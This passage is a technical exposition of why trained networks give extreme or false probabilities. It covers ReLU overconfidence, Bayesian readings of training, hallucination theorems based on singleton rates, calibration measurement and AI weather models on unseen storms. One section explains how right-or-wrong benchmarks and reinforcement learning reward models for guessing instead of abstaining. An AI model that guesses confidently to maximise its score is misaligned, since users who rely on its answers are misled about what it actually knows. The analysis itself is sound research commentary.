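Extreme probabilities can also come from a network's design. Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up nearly any input far enough makes such a classifier almost certain of its prediction.

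The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Scaling up an input traces a straight line away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and return to it, so it must eventually stay in a single region. There, each score changes at a constant rate, and the lead of the class with the fastest-rising score grows without limit. The network computes probabilities from the exponentials of the scores, so that class's probability tends to one. If the gap between two classes' scores grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, 100 units add 10 to the gap, enough to raise a probability from 50 percent to 99.995 percent.

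The theorem requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes' scores change at exactly the same rates within a region. It then holds for all but a negligible set of directions. It applies however the network was trained, so it is not a result about maximum likelihood in particular. Hein and colleagues also consider radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from the data, every bump fades to zero and the network gives all classes nearly equal probability, even though it was trained with the same log loss. Training with log loss can therefore produce either near-certainty or almost complete uncertainty far from the data, depending on the architecture. This supports Bengio's point that the training objective does not determine such answers.

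Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help because the gaps still grow without limit. In experiments on four image datasets, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9 percent confident. The median scaling factor required ranged from 1.5 for handwritten digits to 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images because their pixel values exceeded the maximum, and the theorem does not apply within the valid range. Even on noise images within that range, the network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 82.5 percent, compared with 94.9 percent on real test images.

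They then trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise and on the most misleading images near it. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell to 10 percent, the lowest possible with ten classes, and the error rate on real images did not rise. Confidence fell on some unfamiliar photographs but not others. The same network's average confidence fell from 80 to 26.3 percent on pictures of house numbers, but stayed at 76.4 percent on photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of other kinds of object.

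Changing the architecture can remove the problem at extreme distances. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. Hein's theorem also doesn't apply directly to large language models, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

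### Whether ordinary training is already Bayesian

The most serious objection to Bengio's argument is that minimising log loss can itself produce a Bayesian average. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider a network trained on many short sequences from different sources. For each sequence, a program picks a coin with a random bias and tosses it several times. The network predicts each toss from the earlier ones, without access to the coin's bias.

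Here θ is the coin and x is the whole sequence. The expected log loss depends only on the overall probability of each sequence, which is the sum over coins of P(θ) × P(x given θ). Log loss is strictly proper, so the best predictor must reproduce this mixture, and its forecast for the next toss is the posterior predictive. If all biases are equally likely, the predicted probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After two heads in two tosses, the trained network should therefore give heads a probability of three-quarters, whereas maximum likelihood applied to those two tosses alone would give 1. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses, and its internal states closely resembled the running counts of heads and tails used in the Bayesian formula.

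The same would hold for dams. If the training data covered thousands of dams, half of them with a weak layer, and included many quick emptyings, a network that minimised log loss would forecast a 5 percent risk for a dam of unknown type, which is the answer Bengio wants. It would do so because its training loss included quick emptyings and the share of weak dams in the data served as its prior. If nobody has ever emptied a reservoir quickly, ignoring the weak-layer theory does not increase the network's loss.

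Ortega and colleagues show that a single long stream of data can have a similar effect. A network with finitely many internal states must keep returning to at least one of them, and each return in effect starts a new sequence. But the network is still trained only on situations that occur in the stream. They also assume that some setting of the network can express the Bayesian answer and that training finds it, which they call "a very strong assumption". They say that for combinations of input and memory that did not occur in training, accuracy depends on how well the network generalises.

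Networks can meet these conditions on tasks that researchers design. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which transformers, the architecture behind current language models, reached the Bayesian optimum. However, *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls it "far from clear" that network architectures with memory can represent the optimal predictor and that training will find it.

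*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 makes "Polish" the most probable next word. The paper proposes that pretraining teaches a model to infer what kind of document it is reading, because this helps it predict the next word. On this account, the model's predictions average over the possible kinds of document, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

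As the examples in a prompt accumulate, the model's top-ranked answer provably approaches the best possible one, if each example provides more information about the task than the prompt's unusual format obscures. The proof assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with an unseen state) and that the task in the prompt belongs to that mixture.

The proof also assumes that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and the Bayesian reading follows directly from this assumption. A real model fits only approximately, and a small excess in average log loss allows very large relative errors in the probabilities of rare events. Besides, the theorem concerns which answer ranks first, so it would be little help in determining whether an unlikely but disastrous answer has a probability of one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

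Xie and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial text, and one result fits Bengio's argument better than the objection to it. Larger models learned more accurately from examples in the prompt than smaller models with the same pretraining loss. The prompts joined unrelated examples, which made them improbable under the pretraining distribution, and the pretraining loss did not show how well a model would handle them.

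Another defence of ordinary training relies on its randomness. Developers can train several networks from different random starting weights and average their forecasts. If training leads half the networks to the sound-core theory and half to the weak-layer theory, the average forecast is 5 percent. Even a single training run might in effect draw one explanation at random from something like the posterior.

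This works only if training reaches each theory roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose that the network's design favours the sound-core theory, so that 95 percent of runs end there. Ten independent runs would then all miss the weak layer about 60 percent of the time. The linear case is worse. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on separable data approaches the same boundary from any starting point, so a thousand linear models trained on the same separable data would all become confident in the same answers. Deep networks probably vary more, but that variation does not show that they cover the theories that matter.

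### Testing the Bayesian reading

When researchers can compute the exact posterior predictive, as they can for coin tosses, they can compare it with a network's output to test whether the network's predictions are Bayesian. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers closely matched a Bayesian predictor, even on some kinds of function absent from their pretraining. This is evidence that a network's approximation of Bayesian prediction can extend somewhat beyond its training data.

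Tests on large language models are harder, because nobody can write down the prior that their training data imply. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes earlier Bayesian accounts as arguments made in toy domains, and proposes one for large models in practical settings. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) proposes comparing transformers with almost exact Bayesian predictions, but only on small and moderate-sized problems. Agreement on those problems would make the Bayesian reading more credible, but it would not show that a large model gives the right weight to a theory about an action nobody has tried, because there is no computed posterior or observed frequency to check its forecast against.

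Bengio's alternative faces much the same difficulty, because it too would use a neural network to approximate the posterior. Bengio worries most that the network will give almost no probability to a plausible hypothesis. Sampling from the network would then hardly ever produce that hypothesis, so its absence would go unnoticed. He suggests searching beyond the hypotheses the network considers probable, and making sure that it at least considers the theories humans have written down. That would still leave out any danger that the network had not generated and no human had thought of.

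## Theorems that link pretraining to hallucination

Language models usually answer questions even when their training data don't determine the answer. Given the words "Maria Lind was born on", a base model supplies a date whether or not her birthday appeared in its training data. Since 2023, a small group of computer scientists has proved theorems that set a minimum on how often such answers are false. The minimum holds even if every sentence in the training data is true, so it does not come from models repeating human mistakes.

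*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the first version of the theorem, for a model that writes without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". It derived the result from a more general link between generating text and classifying it, and added an argument about why later training fails to remove the problem. The current version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in April 2026. It keeps the 2025 preprint's inequalities under new numbers, adds an experiment on test instructions, and has a title that puts more of the blame on how developers test models.

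### Predicting a sentence and asserting it

Kalai and Vempala give the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". People often post sentences like this, so a good predictor of text must give them a reasonable probability. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model writes such a sentence unprompted, drawing the name, the place and the day from its probabilities, the sentence is almost certainly false.

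Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary when no rule determines it from other facts. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model could learn. The theorems about missing facts cover only arbitrary facts, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic ones wrong.

### From generating text to judging it

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the newspaper prints each resident's birthday equally often. Ignoring leap years, 1,000 of the possible statements pairing a resident with a birthday are true and 364,000 are false. A model's training data include the birthdays of 800 residents. The other 200 residents' names also appear in the data, but the data contain no information about when they were born.

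A well-calibrated model of the newspaper gives 80 percent of its probability to the 800 birthdays in its training data. It spreads the other 20 percent evenly over the 365 possible dates for each of the remaining 200 people. When text is sampled from the model, 364 in every 365 statements about those 200 people are false, so the overall error rate is 19.9 percent.

Now suppose someone uses the same model to classify statements as true or false. Half the test statements come from the newspaper, and half are false ones picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above one in 364,000, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. It accepts the 800 birthdays in the training data, because each has a probability of one in 1,000. Every statement about the other 200 people has a probability of one in 365,000, so the classifier rejects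 even the true ones. Those make up a fifth of the true half, so the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of the test.

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model, and any source of text that contains no errors,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text above the judge's threshold and the share of the model's output above it. In the town, δ is zero because both shares are 80 percent. The bound is then 20 percent minus 1/364, or 19.7 percent, just under the actual 19.9 percent.

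The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the model generates the accepted ones at more than twice the rate at which they cause mistakes on the test.

The judge can also err by rejecting true statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up a share r of real text, and so r/2 of the test. The model must assign a total probability of at least r − δ to statements below the threshold. Each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E. The remaining probability, at least r − δ − V/E, falls on false statements. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

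If false statements far outnumber true ones, a calibrated model that never generated a falsehood could be used to tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, by checking which statements it gave a high probability. No such model can exist if the data give no way to tell true statements from false ones.

For a model that answers prompts, V/E becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. Kalai and colleagues use the same proof for this case.

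The same link also covers errors that occur because a model's design cannot express the right distinction. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", since both end in "out of". If the two are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

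### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Under the inequality, a model can have a low error rate if its δ is large. A cautious model of the newspaper might give the 800 recorded birthdays 99 percent of its probability and the other 200 people only 1 percent. Its error rate would be about 1 percent, and its δ would be 0.19.

Log loss penalises this caution. Suppose a developer multiplies the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. Let a be the share of real text above the threshold and b the model's share. The expected log loss changes by

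−a ln s + ln(s b + 1 − b)

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is b − a, which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so the model was not at a minimum. For the cautious model, the best value of s is about 0.04, which brings the share back to 80 percent. This lowers the loss by 0.43 nats per printed birthday, far more than the few millionths of a nat at stake in forecasts of a one-in-a-million dam failure. Training to predict the newspaper therefore strongly pushes the model towards stating birthdays it has no information about.

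Like the calibration results of Błasiok and colleagues, this argument assumes a flexible model and concerns the expected loss on new text from the same source. The result reverses if loss is measured only on the training text. The model with the lowest training loss, which is the maximum-likelihood fit in the strictest sense, gives the other 200 people's birthdays zero probability, just as the best fit to a record without snow gives snow zero probability. That model makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that a model that only repeats its training text avoids errors, but they point out that it fails at the basic goal of modelling the distribution. The next issue of the newspaper would probably contain a birthday to which it had given zero probability. So the theorem applies to models that predict new text well, which is what developers want from pretraining and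 mostly get.

A small δ is a weak condition. A model that gave all 365,000 statements the same probability would have none above the threshold, so its δ would be zero. The 2023 theorem uses a more demanding measure, which groups statements by the probability the model gives them and compares each group's total probability with its share of real text. This measure also applies to facts rather than words. Kalai and Vempala explain that trigram models are naturally calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish.

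### Facts that appear only once

In the town, the error rate depended on how much of the newspaper's future content was missing from the training data. Statisticians call this the missing mass, which is the probability that the next example drawn from a source is not in the sample.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a method for estimating it that I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. In the earlier record of ten days' weather, only snow occurs exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next day brings a new kind of weather is one in ten.

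To see why this works, suppose one day is removed from the record at random. It would have been new to someone who had only the other nine exactly when it was the only day of its kind. Ten days are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks quickly as the record grows. The formula that Kalai and colleagues use puts the estimate from a million independent examples within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass, with 99 percent confidence.

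They apply the estimate to questions and answers. In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and one of them is correct, chosen at random and independently of every other question. Some training examples give the correct answer, and others decline to answer. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99 percent

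error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. If the singleton rate is 20 percent and δ is negligible, the third term is 11.8 percentage points with a million examples, and the bound is about 8 percent. With a hundred million examples, the third term falls to 1.5 points and the bound rises to 18 percent.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate, ignoring δ | Error rate that a calibrated method need not exceed |
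|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none (the formula is negative) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which describes a method that nearly reaches the minimum error rate. The method repeats every answer in its training data. For any other question, it declines to answer as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate. So a calibrated model has to make about this many errors on arbitrary facts, but it doesn't have to make more.

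Kalai and colleagues often state the result more simply: if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the hallucination rate is at least 20 percent. The table shows that this is only approximately true, and only for large samples. Below about 330,000 examples, the bound doesn't rule out any hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues also cite *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) as experimental work that largely confirms the relationship.

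The proof uses the fact that training data carry no information about the answer to a question they never answer. Maria Lind's birthday can therefore be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, when the judge has already accepted some of the 365 dates and rejected the others. Half of the test on her birthday consists of the true date and half of false ones. Since every date is still equally likely to be the true one, the judge is wrong half the time on average, whichever dates it accepted. The misclassification rate is then at least about half the missing mass. Doubling this bound, as the general inequality requires, gives approximately the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

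Kalai and Vempala's original theorem is very similar in form to the later one. With 99 percent probability, the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate, minus miscalibration, minus 7/√N, minus 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. The last term is negligible for invented journal references, because false combinations vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays the ratio is one in 364, so the term would subtract 82 percentage points and make the bound vacuous. The later theorem subtracts only half a percentage point for this ratio, so birthdays can serve as its main example.

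Even when "I don't know" is an allowed answer, training data with many admissions of ignorance does not necessarily teach a base model to admit its own. Writers decline to answer when they lack the information themselves, and a calibrated model copies how often they decline, which need not match how often the model lacks the information. If the writers answer 90 percent of questions about birthdays, the model also gives a date about 90 percent of the time, including for people whose birthdays are missing from its data.

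The singleton rate also helps to predict which facts models will get wrong. Country capitals appear repeatedly in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound does not apply to them. Dates that appear only in a single obituary have a high singleton rate. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Scholars list their publications on web pages, CVs and preprint servers, so few references should appear only once, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

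### Why post-training need not remove the errors

The theorems concern pretraining. Developers then work hard to make models more truthful, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models hinders this effort.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice. Some answer must be correct, and there are finitely many candidates, so at least one has a positive probability of being correct. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. A model with no information about Maria Lind's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 if it names a date. The same is true if it can search the web and finds nothing.

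Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks featured on four leaderboards. Nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, WildBench, graders score answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An answer that does not help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains factual errors may get 5 or 6. On one factual quiz, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it was wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

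The scoring rule matters more when a wrong answer could do harm. Suppose a test asks whether operators can safely empty a reservoir quickly, and a model assigns "yes" a probability of 60 percent. "Yes" has an expected score of 0.6, "no" has 0.4, and "I don't know" has zero. A model trained to maximise its score would answer "yes", although few engineers would open the gates with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

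The mathematics is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and it describes only the best strategy for a given test. How far real models follow that strategy is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by test scores, so models end up closer to that strategy. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the effect is. They also report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Right-or-wrong grading was common throughout that period, so it can't have been decisive. The argument is stronger where developers use such grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, because training then directly rewards guessing.

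### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The title of the 2023 paper may lead readers to conclude that every language model must hallucinate. Others have argued for that conclusion on different grounds. Xu and colleagues (2024), for example, used computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do in principle.

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. In their preprint, they describe a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It gives facts such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. OpenAI, which employed three of the four authors, also says in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain.

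Much of the disagreement depends on whether abstaining counts as success. The preprint, citing Xu and colleagues, accepts that no program can answer every computationally hard question, such as a request to decrypt a well-encrypted message, but it counts "I don't know" as a valid reply. A system that must answer everything will therefore make some errors that it could avoid if it were allowed to decline.

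Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) considered a program that receives valid examples of an unknown language but no feedback on its mistakes. They proved that it can eventually produce new strings that are all valid, even though it may never identify the language. According to the preprint, later work found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

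Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, giving up calibration doesn't let a model make new statements while avoiding errors. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that innovates hallucinates with high probability. A model that hallucinates must also innovate, since all its training data are assumed to be true.

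In the town example, any particular statement about the 200 missing birthdays has a one in 365 chance of being true, given the evidence. However a model spreads its probability over those statements, about 364/365 of it is expected to fall on false ones. The cautious model that gave them only 1 percent of its probability was badly calibrated, but it still erred about 1 percent of the time, and only a model that never guesses these birthdays avoids such errors entirely.

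Das and Srivastava's bound also doesn't depend on the size of the training set. This settles a question the 2023 paper left open, which is whether enough data would eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows if one of the paper's assumptions is dropped. More data can reduce how often a model needs to go beyond what it has seen, but it doesn't make the model's new statements about arbitrary facts any more reliable.

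This analysis assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for many physical hazards. Whether a dam survives being emptied quickly depends on its materials and the laws of mechanics, and a model might learn enough about both to answer correctly about a dam absent from its training data. The location of a weak layer in a particular dam is closer to an arbitrary fact. If nobody has recorded it, even a very good predictor cannot infer it, and a cautious system should say that it does not know.

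### Calibrated models that state falsehoods

These theorems are a problem for using calibration as a safety standard for text generators. When the missing mass is large, a model that makes no errors must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". If a town council required its text model to match the newspaper's distribution, the model would have to generate some false birthdays.

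Calibration here compares the model's output with the source text, not a forecaster's stated confidence with what happens. A well-calibrated model of the newspaper gives each possible date for Maria Lind a probability of one in 365, which is the right figure given the evidence. The falsehood arises when software draws one of those dates and states it without indicating how unlikely it was. So the theorem does not establish that the model's probabilities are wrong, or that it assigns high probability to its hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point to research in which a model's own probabilities, or its answers to further questions, helped to identify its hallucinations. A developer with access to that information could use it to make the model abstain.

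The bounds also count all errors equally. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues list this among the limits of their framework, noting that an invented acronym does less harm than a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry, though both add the same amount to the error rate. Two models with a 20 percent error rate could therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

The error rate is also an average over questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues say that users who ask questions from a different distribution may see even more errors. That seems right for users who ask about obscure people, but users who mostly ask about Einstein would see fewer.

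For rare and dangerous subjects, the bounds usually rule nothing out. Kalai and Vempala extend their theorem to several kinds of fact at once, with a separate minimum hallucination rate for each. Suppose safe doses of unusual drugs appear in one document in a million. The singleton rate for this kind of fact, measured against all documents, then cannot exceed one in a million. With 100 million documents, the theorem subtracts more than 6 in 10,000 for sampling error alone, over 600 times as much. The minimum is then below zero, so a model could get every dose right or every dose wrong without contradicting the theorem.

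## Experiments on calibration and on extremes absent from training

The theorems on hallucination apply to models that are close to calibrated, so it matters which real models meet that condition. Researchers can measure calibration well for probabilities such as 30 percent, but hardly at all for probabilities such as one in a million. The most informative experiments on severe events come from weather forecasting, where researchers have tested AI models on record-breaking heat and on storms stronger than any in the training data.

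### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model makes 1,000 rain forecasts. An auditor sorts them into bins by stated probability and compares each bin's average forecast with how often it rained.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 600 | 5% | 6% |
| 20 to 80% | 300 | 40% | 30% |
| 80 to 100% | 100 | 90% | 85% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the one before it, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Here it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 4.1 percentage points. The ECE depends on where the auditor sets the bin edges, so some studies use a variant, SmoothECE, which replaces the bins with smoothly overlapping groups.

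When a question has several possible answers, most studies check only the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model passes if, for example, it is right on 70 percent of the questions where its top answer has a probability of 70 percent. With four options, the top answer always has a probability of at least 25 percent, so the check never covers a probability of one in a million.

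An auditor could look for such forecasts directly, but a bin of ordinary size would be too small to help. If she has 300 correct forecasts of 30 percent, the observed share will fall between 25 and 35 percent about 95 percent of the time, which is a useful check. But if 300 forecasts each give a dam failure a probability of one in a million and the true rate is one in 1,000, she will probably still see no failure, as in the 300-day flood test, and the reliability diagram will look the same as if the forecasts were correct. Seeing no failure is therefore only weak evidence for the model, although a single failure would be strong evidence against it.

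More data would reveal the error, but the error would add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the ECE.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Interest in the calibration of neural networks grew after Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern image classifiers tended to be overconfident. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a single constant, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out examples. The method is still widely used, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as often more effective than changes to training such as label smoothing.

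Temperature scaling can change rare probabilities by orders of magnitude. In a model with two classes, dividing the scores by 1.5 turns a forecast of one in a billion into one in a million, and dividing them by 2 turns it into one in 32,000. Common cases dominate the held-out loss and so determine the divisor, with no guarantee that it also suits rare cases.

The best-known early result for language models is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but post-training with reinforcement learning made the match worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report for the general claim that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration, even when accuracy improves.

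A multiple-choice answer can fit in a single token, but open answers are harder to score because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration over meanings. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 70 percent. They ran over 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions included trivia, school and competition mathematics, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models.

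Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy, so a model that got most questions wrong usually had correspondingly low confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the relabelling argument of Błasiok and colleagues. Here a relabelling shifts probability towards or away from the model's most likely answer. If the network can predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates any text, pretraining should find any such shift that lowers the log loss.

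That explanation gives no reason to expect calibration after training on something other than a proper score, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The clearest comparison uses three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies with log loss were both fairly well calibrated. A third version was trained further with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of replies that people prefer relative to ones they reject, and it was badly miscalibrated. Maximum likelihood therefore gave better calibration here than direct preference optimisation did, which critics who trace confident errors to maximum likelihood need to explain.

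Reasoning before answering also made calibration worse on mathematics. This was expected from the explanation, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100 percent of their replies.

These results provide little evidence about rare answers. An answer that a model gives once in 1,000 replies has only a 5 percent chance of appearing among 50 samples, and the measure ignores every answer except the most common one. The explanation also assumes that each set of test questions resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. Trivia questions probably meet that condition, but questions about a hazard that hardly anyone has written about do not. Correcting a model's confidence on those questions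 would barely change its average loss.

Later work has tried to identify which part of post-training worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from that of the training. The format seems to matter. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

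*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on the phrasing. If a model's estimate of a risk changes when someone rewords the question, it is unclear which estimate a safety case should use.

### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

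Under Kalai and Vempala's theorem, a model can hallucinate substantially less than the singleton rate only if it is miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data and then deliberately miscalibrating some models.

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. The training facts were rows from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated rows that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. A calibrated model would have to make about twice as many errors. These models could make fewer because their miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

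Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. They measured how often the models hallucinated when writing freely and how accurate they were when a prompt asked for a particular fact. In one experiment with T5-Small, the singleton rate was about 28 percent. For the last third of training, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose, the hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent, and accuracy on prompted facts stayed roughly the same. In an ordinary run, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed high.

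The GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, did not show an effect of that size. Repetition late in training increased their hallucination rate. Repetition at the start reduced it, but only by 8 to 10 percent, and combining the two made little difference. The amount of miscalibration therefore cannot predict the result on its own, and a developer would have to test whether the method helps a particular model.

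Miao and Kearns suggest that, where the method works, it concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model generates uncertain ones less often. The cautious model of the town newspaper avoided errors in the same way. This helps a program that writes biographies but could be harmful in one that estimates risks, because unfamiliar statements lose probability whether they are true or false. If a single document in the training data mentions a weak layer in a dam, a model trained this way might give that possibility even less weight.

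### What squared error asks for

Weather models predict quantities such as temperature and wind speed. A deterministic model gives one number for each place and time, and developers usually train AI models of this kind to minimise squared error. This is also a form of maximum likelihood. If a model treats the temperature y as Gaussian, with mean μ and a fixed standard deviation σ, its log loss is

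(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π))

The second term does not depend on μ, so the forecasts with the lowest squared error also have the lowest log loss.

Training on squared error fits μ but not σ, so the probability of an extreme depends on the assumed σ. Suppose the forecast is 30 degrees. Under the Gaussian, the probability that the temperature will exceed 40 is about one in 3.5 million if σ is 2 degrees and about one in 32,000 if σ is 2.5 degrees. The best μ is the same in both cases, so training gives no reason to prefer either figure.

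Squared error also favours forecasting the mean, which can hide a rare extreme. If a storm has a 10 percent chance of producing winds of 60 metres per second and a 90 percent chance of producing winds of 20, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 24. A town that saw only this number would have no warning of the stronger winds, even though the forecast is optimal under the training objective.

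### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on five versions of the 1979 to 2015 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. For each version they used five random sets of starting weights, which made 25 models in all.

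The test cases were 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached roughly Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for Category 5 at a central air pressure of 970 hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure indicating a stronger cyclone.

| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
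| A random quarter, with all strong tropical cyclones kept | About the same |
| All samples with tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or above (also a quarter) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Samples with such cyclones in the western Pacific only | Partial success on storms there |
| Samples with such cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Partial success on storms there |

The random removal shows that the models failed because the strong storms were missing, not because the training set was smaller. If a forecast started when a storm was already stronger than anything tropical in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

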